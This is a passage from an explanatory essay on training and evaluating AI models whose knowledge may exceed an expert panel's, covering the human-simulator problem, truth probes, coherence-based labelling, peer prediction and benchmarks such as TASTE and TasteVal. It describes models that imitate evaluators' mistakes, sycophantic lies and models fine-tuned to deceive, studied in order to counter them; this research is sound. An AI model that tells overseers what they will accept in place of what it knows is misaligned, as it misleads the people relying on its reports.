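The main reason for optimism is that a direct translator is simpler than a human simulator. It only has to put into words what the model has already worked out, whereas a simulator also needs an account of what people know and how they reason. Training tends to produce simple solutions, so it might produce the translator first. Developers could strengthen this tendency by penalising complexity or long computation.

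Christiano and colleagues find a counterexample to each version of this argument. If the model's picture of the world becomes vastly more detailed than ours, translating it into human terms may take more computation than imitating human reasoning, which doesn't grow with the model. A penalty on computation also fails if the human reasoning is easy to imitate, as it is on the misleading slides, where the experts go straight from a visible feature to a yes. The simulator can also reuse what the model learned about human opinion in pretraining. These failures are possible, but the counterexamples are not evidence of what usually happens. In 2021 Christiano estimated a chance of about 50% that some method could solve the problem even in the worst case.

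Whether honesty carries over from questions people can check to questions they can't is partly an empirical matter, and *Experimentally evaluating whether honesty generalizes* called for experiments on it. Some later results are encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* fine-tuned models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, could usually recover the correct answer even when the model's output was wrong. So a model can imitate someone's mistakes and still represent the truth internally, as Yudkowsky's actress does.

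*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on any one of five types of true and false statement worked well on the other four. A probe trained on all the types, including various forms of lying, worked on all of them. This suggests that models have a general representation of truth. But a probe trained on sycophantic lies, which tell users what they want to hear, failed on the five basic types. The link between sycophancy and the other types was also weaker in chat models than in the same models before their later training. Sycophancy is the type closest to predicting what experts would accept, so the evidence for a general representation is weakest for the type that matters most to developers.

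Other results suggest that truth isn't always the easiest thing for a model to learn. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that learn from easy questions with known answers and methods that use no labels. Models had to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy when the prompt said that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Extra punctuation usually lowered accuracy by less than 5 points. When models had to judge whether political statements were true, nearly every method tracked the statement's political leaning more closely than its accuracy.

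The loss of accuracy is a bad sign because a character's agreement resembles a panel's approval. The methods also assigned about as much confidence to political value judgments as to mathematics, which would hide the difference between a factual dispute and a moral one. But Canavan and colleagues used small models for most of these tests, did not let them reason before answering, and did not test methods that fine-tune the model. Larger models that can reason might do better.

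A result from reinforcement learning shows how a model's starting tendencies and the panel's mistakes could combine. According to *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), developers can predict how a behaviour will change from how common it is before reinforcement learning and how much more reward it earns than the average answer. For two competing behaviours, this gives roughly

growth of a behaviour ∝ π × (1 − π) × G

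where π is the share of the model's answers that show the behaviour and G is its reward advantage over the alternative. If the same rule applies to translating and simulating, G is zero on every case the panel gets right, so reinforcement learning would leave the starting mix alone. A model that mostly reported its own reading of the slides would keep doing so. Each misleading slide with a wrong label gives simulation a small advantage. It would grow slowly while it was rare and faster as it became common, even if the panel were right about nearly everything else.

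## Targets from outcomes, consistency and mutual prediction

The wrong labels on the misleading slides all come from the panel's verdicts. A developer could train on something else, such as what later happened to the patient, how consistent the model's answers are with each other, or how well one answer helps predict another. Each of these depends on another source of information about the truth, which may also be missing or wrong.

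### Learning from the result

The clearest case of outcomes beating experts comes from the board game Go, where the rules settle who won. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go without seeing any human games. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues describe in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, it started with random moves and played against itself. For each position, its neural network gives every possible move a probability and forecasts the winner. A search then uses the network to explore possible continuations and picks a better move than the network would alone. After each game, training lowers this penalty, plus a small term that keeps the network simple:

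penalty = (result − forecast)² − Σ (search's preference for a move) × log(network's probability for that move)

The first part trains the model to forecast the actual winner, and the search relies on those forecasts. The second part is the same cross-entropy that trains a model on a panel's vote shares, except that the targets come from the search instead of the experts.

For comparison, Silver and colleagues trained a network of the same design on games between human amateurs. They tested both networks on professional games.

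| Test on professional games | Trained on human games | Trained by self-play for three days |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the move the professional played | 54.3% | 49.0% |
| Squared error in forecasting the winner | 0.207 | 0.177 |

The network trained on human games predicted professionals' moves better, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. After 72 hours, the self-taught player won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It also came to prefer corner sequences that professionals had not known. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute its strength to being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

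Human games were still a good starting point for some programs. AlphaGo Master learned from them before it played against itself, and it beat leading professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat Master 89–11. That match doesn't isolate the effect of the human games, because Master also used hand-designed features.

Go is unusually well suited to learning from outcomes. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in three days, and each ended with a certain result that took almost no effort to determine. Computer-checked proofs likewise remove the need for a panel in mathematics, though people still have to check that the formal statement expresses the question they meant to ask.

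### Patients' pain and missed court dates

In medicine, a developer usually has to wait for an outcome and record it. Goldberg's most accurate formula for psychiatric patients took its weights from their diagnoses instead of the psychologists' ratings, and researchers have since done something similar with knee X-rays. Radiologists grade knee arthritis on a scale that doctors developed decades ago in white British populations, but many patients with low grades are in severe pain.

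The researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported in the X-rayed knee, then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. The network's predictions explained 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. This comparison favours the network because the radiologists were grading visible damage, not predicting pain.

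Black patients' pain was on average 10.6 points worse on a 100-point scale than other patients'. Among patients with the same radiologist's grade, the difference was still 9.7 points, but among those with the same network score it was 6.1. So the X-rays contained signs related to pain that the standard grades left out. A network trained without any Black patients explained only 2.3 times as much of the gap as the grades did, compared with about 4.9 times for networks trained on racially mixed groups of the same size.

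The researchers couldn't tell which features of the knee the network was using. Pain also depends on things outside the knee, such as stress, so a network that predicts pain well is not necessarily better at assessing arthritis. Even the best predictions left most of the variation in pain unexplained.

An outcome may also exist for only some of the cases. Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using New York City bail hearings, where a judge decides whether to release a defendant until trial. New York law told judges to consider the risk that the defendant would miss a court date. The researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the defendant's record. In their simulations, following the model could cut missed court dates and similar failures by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without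 a rise in failures.

These figures are hard to establish because the model would have released some defendants whom judges jailed, and nobody knows whether those defendants would have missed a court date. The judges may also have noticed something that isn't in the file, in which case the jailed defendants would be riskier than released ones with the same record.

Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with part of the problem by comparing strict and lenient judges who saw similar defendants. Suppose lenient judges release 90 of every 100 defendants and strict judges release 80. The outcomes of the 90 are known, so the researchers can let the model choose ten of them to jail and count how many of the remaining 80 missed a court date. They can then compare that count with the number who missed one among the strict judges' 80, without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. The method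 can test only decisions to jail more people than the lenient judges did.

A later analysis of New York judges reached a more cautious conclusion. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, the economist Ashesh Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of them make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. This doesn't show that every judge makes such mistakes. Some apparent errors may reflect aims other than the recorded outcome. For example, a judge may accept a higher risk of a missed court date to release a parent with young children.

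### Labels that fit together

When no outcome is available, a developer can look for answers that are consistent with one another. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, introduced a method called internal coherence maximization (ICM), which creates training labels without asking anyone for a verdict. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

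score = α × Σ log P(label | its case, all other cases with their labels) − number of contradictions

For the first part, a pretrained model estimates how probable each case's label is, given all the other cases and their labels. The total is high when the labels follow a single concept that the model recognises. The second part counts violations of simple rules, for example when two different answers to the same sum are both marked correct. The number α sets the balance between the two parts.

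Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposing claims, one about whether lying or honesty is more harmless and the other about whether cheating on software tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Exactly one claim in each pair must be true, which leaves four possible labellings. The labelling that favours honesty and correct code scores highest, because the model associates both with being harmless. Logic alone would equally allow the opposite labelling.

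The search starts with about eight randomly labelled cases. At each step it picks a case, gives it the label the model finds most probable given the other labels, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps every change that raises the score and, early on, some that lower it. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy fell only moderately when all the starting labels were wrong.

| Task | Fine-tuned on correct answers | Fine-tuned on one person's labels per case | Fine-tuned on ICM labels |
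|---|---|---|---|
| Is this solution to a maths problem correct? | 78.1% | – | 77.0% |
| Is this answer true or a common misconception? | 92.0% | – | 90.9% |
| Which chatbot reply is better? | – | 65.5% | 68.0% |
| Which of two blog posts did a man write? | 80.5% | – | 79.7% |

On chatbot replies, the correct answer was the majority verdict of four people, so beating single annotators' labels shows only that ICM avoided some of their random errors. The blog posts are a better test because the bloggers had reported their own gender. Five human annotators were right on 60% of a sample of 100 pairs, about 20 points below the model. But they weren't experts, and people don't train to tell a blogger's gender from a post.

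Wen and colleagues also used ICM to label 5,000 pairs of replies, then trained an assistant based on a commercial model, Claude 4 Sonnet, to produce the replies that the labels favoured. On average it scored about the same as an assistant trained with Anthropic's own human labels, doing better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The scores came from another of Anthropic's reward models, so the test measured agreement with the company's existing standards.

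### Where coherence fails

ICM can find only concepts that the model already connects with the question. Wen and colleagues invented a reader who prefers poems that mention the sun, then used ICM to judge which of two poems was better. ICM matched this reader's preferences no better than guessing, because the model did not associate good poems with the sun. ICM could miss a panel's special definition of atypia for the same reason.

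The model may also prefer the wrong concept. Canavan and colleagues found that methods of this kind followed political leaning more closely than accuracy. They used a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute and repeatedly feeds a model's labels back to it as examples. They also tested what happens when one answer is rare, by having models separate malicious computer commands from safe ones after seeing examples of which at least 99% were safe. No method that learned from those examples without labels had an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance. A method trained on a separate set of easy questions with known answers reached 0.87 with the larger of two models. Atypia could be similarly rare in a hospital's archive. Without correct answers from the same task, a developer might not notice such a failure until it caused harm.

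A more basic objection is that a coherent set of beliefs can be false. The five annotators who judged the blog posts never contradicted themselves but were wrong on 40% of the test pairs. Philosophers raise the same objection to reflective equilibrium, the method of adjusting principles and particular judgments until they agree.

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, attribute the method's success to pretraining. A model trained on a very large amount of text tends to assign higher probability to true sets of answers than to false ones, and maximising coherence exploits that tendency. They prove that when a developer has some known answers and prefers simple explanations of them, judging simplicity with the best available model of the world gives the strongest worst-case guarantee. The guarantee is therefore limited by how accurately the pretrained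 model represents the subject. For the case with no known answers, they offer a conjecture.

Suppose the model learned from textbooks that repeat the mistaken rule the pathologists applied to the ten misleading slides. If all ten slides carry the wrong label, the model predicts each label from the others with a probability of 0.9. The slides then add 10 × log 0.9 = −1.1 to the first part of the score, before multiplying by α. If all ten carry the correct label, the labels conflict with the textbooks, so the model gives each one a probability of only 0.6, and the slides add −5.1. ICM would therefore choose the wrong labels. If the textbooks had explained that the change is harmless, the two numbers could be reversed, and ICM would correct the panel without seeing any of its votes.

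Known answers can help the search choose between coherent alternatives. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies ICM to predicting how different groups of people would answer survey questions. For the three groups it predicted worst, people answered the four questions on which the model was least confident, and the search ran again with those answers fixed. Accuracy for Nigeria rose by 33%, although the new labels were less coherent than the ones the method had chosen on its own. Checking only the least confident cases would miss those where the model is confident but wrong, so a developer should also check some cases at random.

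### Rewarding answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction comes from economics, where researchers use it to reward honest reports that nobody can check. Like the surprisingly popular rule, it relies on predictions of what other people will answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. Several participants answer the same question, and a separate model, here called the predictor, estimates how probable one participant's answer is before and after reading another's:

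score = log P(other answer | this answer) − log P(other answer)

An answer earns a positive score if it made the other answer easier to predict. Each participant's total comes from repeating this scoring with the other participants' answers and, if there are several predictors, with each predictor.

Suppose two pathologists from the 100-slide example judge slides, half of which show atypia, and agree on 72.4% of them. A predictor that knows this rate but can't read slides initially gives each of the second pathologist's possible verdicts a probability of 0.5. After seeing the first pathologist's verdict, it gives a probability of 0.724 that the second's will match. The first pathologist scores log(0.724/0.5) = 0.37 when the two agree and log(0.276/0.5) = −0.59 when they don't. On average, honest verdicts score 0.10, and reporting the opposite of what one believes scores −0.33.

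Qiu and colleagues give a general guarantee for this kind of score. If everyone else is honest, no participant can expect to gain by lying, and no other stable pattern of behaviour gives anyone a higher expected score. This does not ensure that honest answers are true.

The guarantee assumes that all participants and predictors share the same prior, meaning that they agree beforehand on how likely each combination of answers is. Real experts from different schools of thought don't. Qiu and colleagues prove a weaker version for people whose priors differ but come from the same population. With n participants and m predictors, nobody can gain more than ε by lying, with probability 1 − δ, if

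m, n ≥ (16(I + L)/ε) × log((I + L)/ε + A/δ)

A is the number of possible answers, I limits how much one answer can reveal about another, and L limits how far people's priors differ. With I and L both equal to 1, two possible answers, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 1,300 participants and as many predictors. In the pathologists' example, honest verdicts earn only 0.10 on average, so the guarantee would mean little with a larger ε. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The method can work with far fewer participants, but the theorem gives no guarantee for a panel of five.

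### Results with a tiny predictor

Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned a model with 8 billion parameters on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then used a predictor with only 135 million parameters to score answers from four copies of a model, one of them told to deceive, and trained the damaged model on 120,000 pairs of high- and low-scoring answers. This recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than training on direct judgments of the answers by a model with 7 billion parameters.

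The same training hardly changed a model that had not been taught to deceive. The result is evidence that peer prediction can restore honesty, but not that it adds knowledge or improves a model beyond its original level.

Using a small predictor was an advantage. When deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of a judge that graded their answers, the judge did worse than random guessing at detecting deception. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold. Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror. A weak juror depends more on an informant than a capable juror who can work out the answer alone, so it matters more whether the informant's testimony is honest or misleading.

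Scores were a poorer guide to whether an individual answer was correct. Their correlation with correctness was 0.19 with a 0.5-billion-parameter predictor and −0.16 with a 7-billion-parameter one. For a 7-billion-parameter judge, the correlation was 0.24. Average scores tracked average accuracy well in mathematics (correlation 0.80), but not in the humanities (0.02) or general knowledge (−0.56).

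### When everyone makes the same mistake

On a misleading slide, 70% of pathologists give the wrong answer. A pathologist who answers correctly will usually disagree with the colleague whose verdict the predictor is trying to guess. The correct answer therefore scores an average of 0.3 × 0.37 − 0.7 × 0.59 = −0.30, while the common wrong answer scores 0.08. A model trained on these scores would learn to repeat the misconception, even if every pathologist reported honestly.

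Written answers could avoid this penalty because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where other people will go wrong. A pathologist could write that the change on the slide is harmless but that most colleagues will take it for atypia. Given this explanation, a predictor would assign a 70% chance to the next pathologist giving the wrong verdict, so the explanation would earn about 0.08, the same as the common mistake. The score would then stop penalising the truth, but it still wouldn't favour it.

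Experiments with deceptive participants give some idea of what happens when wrong answers are in the majority. With four participants and a predictor of 7 billion parameters, the method rewarded deception whenever at least two participants were deceptive. With a predictor of 0.36 billion parameters, honest answers still earned more reward when two of the four were deceptive, and the results were mixed when three were. A shared misconception is probably harder to handle, because experts who learned the same false rule will give the same answer for the same reason, while deceptive models may each make up a different story.

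### What could correct the misleading slides

Peer prediction can't correct the ten slides on its own, because it rewards agreement with people who are mostly wrong. ICM could correct them if the model's pretraining data contained the right reading and that reading came more naturally to the model than the textbook mistake.

Of the three signals, only outcomes could correct an error that everyone makes, including the people who wrote the model's training text. For the slides, the obvious outcome is whether the woman later develops cancer. Suppose, using invented figures, that 8% of women with real atypia develop cancer within ten years, compared with 2% of those with the harmless change. Among 200 women whose slides have the misleading feature, a developer would expect 16 cancers if the change is atypia and 4 if it is harmless, which is usually enough to tell the two apart. Only one slide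 in ten has this feature, so the test would take about 2,000 slides and ten years of records.

The records would also have to be independent of the panel's verdicts. A verdict of atypia can lead to yearly mammograms, and more frequent mammograms find more cancers. If the panel wrongly calls the harmless change atypia, the women given that diagnosis will have more recorded cancers than similar women who returned to routine screening, and the outcomes will seem to confirm the mistake. A developer would need a group of women who had the same follow-up whatever the pathologists said.

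## How to tell whether a model has surpassed the panel

Suppose a developer uses outcomes or some other signal to train a model that reads all 100 slides correctly. The developer still has to find out that it is better than the panel. The usual test scores a model against the panel's majority label, and on that test the perfect model scores lower than an imitator that gives the population majority's answer on every slide.

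| Slides | Always-right model matches the majority of five | Imitator matches the majority of five |
|---|---|---|
| 60 easy | 60 × 0.991 = 59.5 | 60 × 0.991 = 59.5 |
| 30 hard | 30 × 0.837 = 25.1 | 30 × 0.837 = 25.1 |
| 10 misleading | 10 × 0.163 = 1.6 | 10 × 0.837 = 8.4 |
| Score out of 100 | 86.2 | 93.0 |
| Slides it really gets right | 100 | 90 |

The always-right model matches the panel exactly when the panel is right, so its score equals the panel's accuracy. The imitator scores almost seven points higher because it also makes the panel's mistakes. The gap widens with a larger panel. Against the majority of 21 experts, the always-right model scores 89.5 and the imitator 98.9.

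Both models would still look better than an ordinary expert from outside the panel, who matches the majority of five on only 79.0 slides. But if 21 of the 40 slides with a 70/30 vote were misleading, instead of 10, the always-right model would score 78.8, and the developer would conclude that it was slightly worse than an ordinary expert.

### Judging research proposals with TASTE

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knows which of two projects would have been more useful, so the answer key is researchers' preferences.

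Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that could have prompted 93 proposals by human researchers, then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. Each researcher first worked alone, then discussed disagreements with a partner and revised the scores. They also rated their confidence.

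Researchers' first scores agreed very little. When a researcher preferred one proposal to another, researchers other than their discussion partner shared the preference only 53% of the time. For scores revised after the discussion and given with strong confidence, the figure was 68%. Averaging the partners' first scores did not raise agreement, so the discussion did more than cancel random errors.

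Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals that one strongly confident researcher had scored at least two points apart, and limited each proposal to ten pairs, which left 92 pairs. Each label is therefore a single researcher's judgment after discussion, and two researchers supplied 65 of the 92 labels.

The estimate of how well a person would do comes from comparing each label with scores from the two researchers who had not discussed those proposals with the label's author. These scores agreed with the label on 77% of pairs. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the labels on 60% of pairs, and the other 18 models matched on between 41% and 59%. Random guessing would score between about 40% and 60% nineteen times in twenty.

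The gap between people and models is less certain than these figures suggest, because four proposals appear in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, the human estimate drops to 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. But on the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, people agreed with the label 83% of the time.

### Worse judgment, or different judgment?

The low scores could mean that models are poor judges of research, or that models are sometimes right when they disagree with these researchers. If the researchers' preferences were unrelated to which project would prove more useful, a perfect judge would score about 50%.

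Some of the evidence clearly points to poor judgment. Several models changed their estimates a lot when the same two proposals appeared in the opposite order, by up to 25 percentage points on average, which a good judge would not do. The models that did this most tended to score lower. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question shown with it, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, Fable 5 scored 31%, and hiding the question raised its score to 47%.

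In the main test, Baig and colleagues asked models to predict a particular researcher's scores, and in another they asked for the models' own opinions of which proposal was better. A model that knew the researchers' tastes but disagreed with them would score higher when predicting than when giving its own opinion. Fable 5 scored 60% either way, and Claude Opus 5 scored 51% when predicting and 62% when giving its own opinion. So there is no sign that these models understood the researchers' tastes and had better judgment than they did. However, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, and a model could have good judgment about research and still know little about ten particular people.

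On the 63 pairs where the other researchers' scores mostly supported the label, Fable 5 still disagreed with the label 36% of the time, so one researcher's quirks don't fully explain the gap.

The best evidence for a real difference in judgment comes from asking the models which proposal in each pair was more important, more feasible or more novel. Fable 5's ratings of importance had a correlation of 0.75 with its own preferences but only 0.23 with the researchers' labels. Its ratings of novelty had a correlation of 0.12 with its preferences and 0.36 with the labels. So part of the disagreement may be about priorities, and it isn't obvious that the researchers had them right. Priorities also accounted for 21% of the 129 disagreements recorded in the researchers' own discussions. But the models may have misjudged what is important.

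Separating the two explanations would require carrying out both projects in a sample of the disputed pairs and comparing the results. An easier step is to give the reviewers more time. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including discussion, and a commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough for either the people or the models to form a considered opinion.

### Replacing an expert with the model

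Statistical tests can show whether a model is at least as good a panel member as a person. The Alternative Annotator Test, for example, leaves out each expert in turn and checks whether the model agrees with the remaining experts about as well as the omitted expert does. The same experts have to label every case, which is often impractical.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed this requirement. Their test draws a random sample of cases, picks a few human verdicts on each and measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha. It then replaces one verdict per case with the model's, measures agreement again and repeats the whole process many times. The model passes if, in at least 95% of the repetitions, agreement falls by less than a set margin:

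margin = 0.1 × (1 − agreement among the humans)

This version of the test applies to the panel size for which the factor of 0.1 was calibrated. If the humans' alpha is 0.6, the panel's alpha may drop to 0.56 with the model included. About 100 cases are often enough for the test. Across 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when each model used the prompting method that suited it best.

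Adding a model can raise agreement above the human level, as it did in many of the passing cases, without the model having better judgment than the panel. If half of the 100 slides show atypia, three pathologists have an alpha of 0.45. Replacing one of them with the always-right model raises it to 0.52, and replacing one with the imitator raises it to 0.58. Both models pass easily, but a developer who ranked them by agreement, as Omar and colleagues suggest for comparing models, would choose the imitator.

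Omar and colleagues checked their test against known answers in simulations where annotators saw the correct label with some noise. That covers random error but not a misconception that most annotators share. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, similarly treats agreement as an indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure of label quality.

These tests can help decide whether a model can do a panel member's job, but they can't show that it has surpassed the panel. They also fail on cases no human can judge, because experts who are guessing agree only by chance. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the humans' alpha is at least 0.2.

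### Blind review of disagreements

A developer can concentrate on cases where the model and the panel disagree, because the other cases cannot show which is better. In a blind review, experts see a disputed case with both verdicts and choose between them without knowing which came from the model. Otherwise, they might defer to colleagues or to a machine with a good reputation.

The always-right model disagrees with the majority of five on 13.8 slides out of 100, and the imitator disagrees on 7.0. The table shows how often another pathologist would side with each model, first after seeing only the same slide and then after also seeing the result of the further tissue test from the earlier example.

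| Reviewer | Sides with the always-right model | Sides with the imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Another pathologist, same slide | 46% | 71% |
| Pathologist with the further test | 84% | 74% |

A reviewer with the same slide and training as the panel rejects most of the perfect model's corrections, because 8.4 of the 13.8 disputes are on misleading slides. New evidence reverses the ranking, and an explanation from the model might too if it points to something the reviewer can check, such as a group of cells that everyone overlooked. An explanation could also mislead, so the reviewer should see equally good arguments for both verdicts.

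The pattern of disagreements can be informative too. Krause and colleagues compared their retinopathy model with the specialists' consensus and found 257 differences. In 56 of these the two grades were at least two steps apart, and in 53 of those 56 the model had given the more severe grade. The researchers attribute this to their decision to set the model to miss as few cases as possible. A developer who saw only the number of disagreements might have blamed the model's ability to read the images.

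In a small blind trial in December 2025, Baig and colleagues entered two AI-written proposals in the first selection round of a real research fellowship, alongside proposals by professional researchers. One came 37th out of 74 and the other came last, and nobody noticed that an AI had written them. Two proposals are too few to measure anything, and the team had picked them from 40, but the trial shows that blind comparison is practical even for research ideas.

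Blind review can identify some right answers that the panel's own votes would miss, because people can often recognise a right answer that they would not have found. When reviewers can't tell which answer is right, blind review measures which one they find more convincing.

### Holding back a stronger reference

A developer can also keep a set of better-informed verdicts out of training and use them only for scoring. Whether this fixes the problem depends on what made the verdicts better informed.

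| Reference | Always-right model | Imitator |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of five | 86.2 | 93.0 |
| Majority of five who read more carefully but keep their beliefs | 90.1 | 99.9 |
| Majority of five who have the further test | 99.1 | 90.3 |

The careful panel is more accurate than the original one, but scoring against it gives the imitator a nearly perfect score and widens its lead over the better model. The better model ranks first only when both are scored against the new evidence. This kind of reference covers only the cases that the extra evidence can settle, but those can include cases nobody could have judged from the slide alone.

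### Waiting for outcomes

Outcomes don't depend on anyone's ability to judge the case, so they are the best evidence when experts can't follow the model's reasoning. The developer has to record the model's and the panel's verdicts before the outcome is known, and needs outcomes mainly for the cases on which they differ. If the model is right in 60% of those disputes, the developer needs about 200 of them to be reasonably confident that it is better than the panel. At 14 disputes per 100 slides, that requires about 1,400 slides, and more if the outcome is only loosely related to the right answer, as later cancer is to atypia.

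For research, one possible outcome is how quickly other papers cite the work. *TastyBench* fits a straight line to a paper's citation count over time and ranks papers by its slope. This needs no expert raters, but the citations come from the same field, so a misconception shared across the field can affect them too. The measure also favours practical improvements that many others can use. It can't score a proposal that nobody carried out, which rules out most of the pairs in TASTE.

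### Testing on neighbouring questions

When a question has no checkable answer, a similar question may have one. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) measures research judgment by experimental results instead of experts' opinions. It has eight tasks, each an open-ended problem in AI development. The tested model designs experiments and interprets the results, while a separate AI agent, the same for every model, writes the code. The score is the amount of compute the model needs to match the best attempt by a human expert. Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two per task.

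The best of 20 models, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts' best attempts, with a confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. So a model can have better experimental judgment than experts even while models barely beat chance at predicting which proposals experts like. This weakens the case that low scores on TASTE reflect poor research judgment in general. The evidence is not conclusive, because TasteVal gives the model its problem, while the researchers in TASTE also had to weigh whether a problem was worth studying, and because Opus 5.5 is newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested.

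Success on neighbouring questions supports trust in a model's other answers only if some of those questions fool people. On slides with known answers that the panel majority gets right, whether easy or hard, the always-right model and the imitator both score 100%. A developer has to find slides on which a later test overturned the majority, and check whether the model gave the test's answer. A model that does so repeatedly, without having seen the test results, deserves some trust on slides that no test can settle. How much depends on whether people make the same kind of mistake on both sets of slides, which the developer can argue for but not prove.
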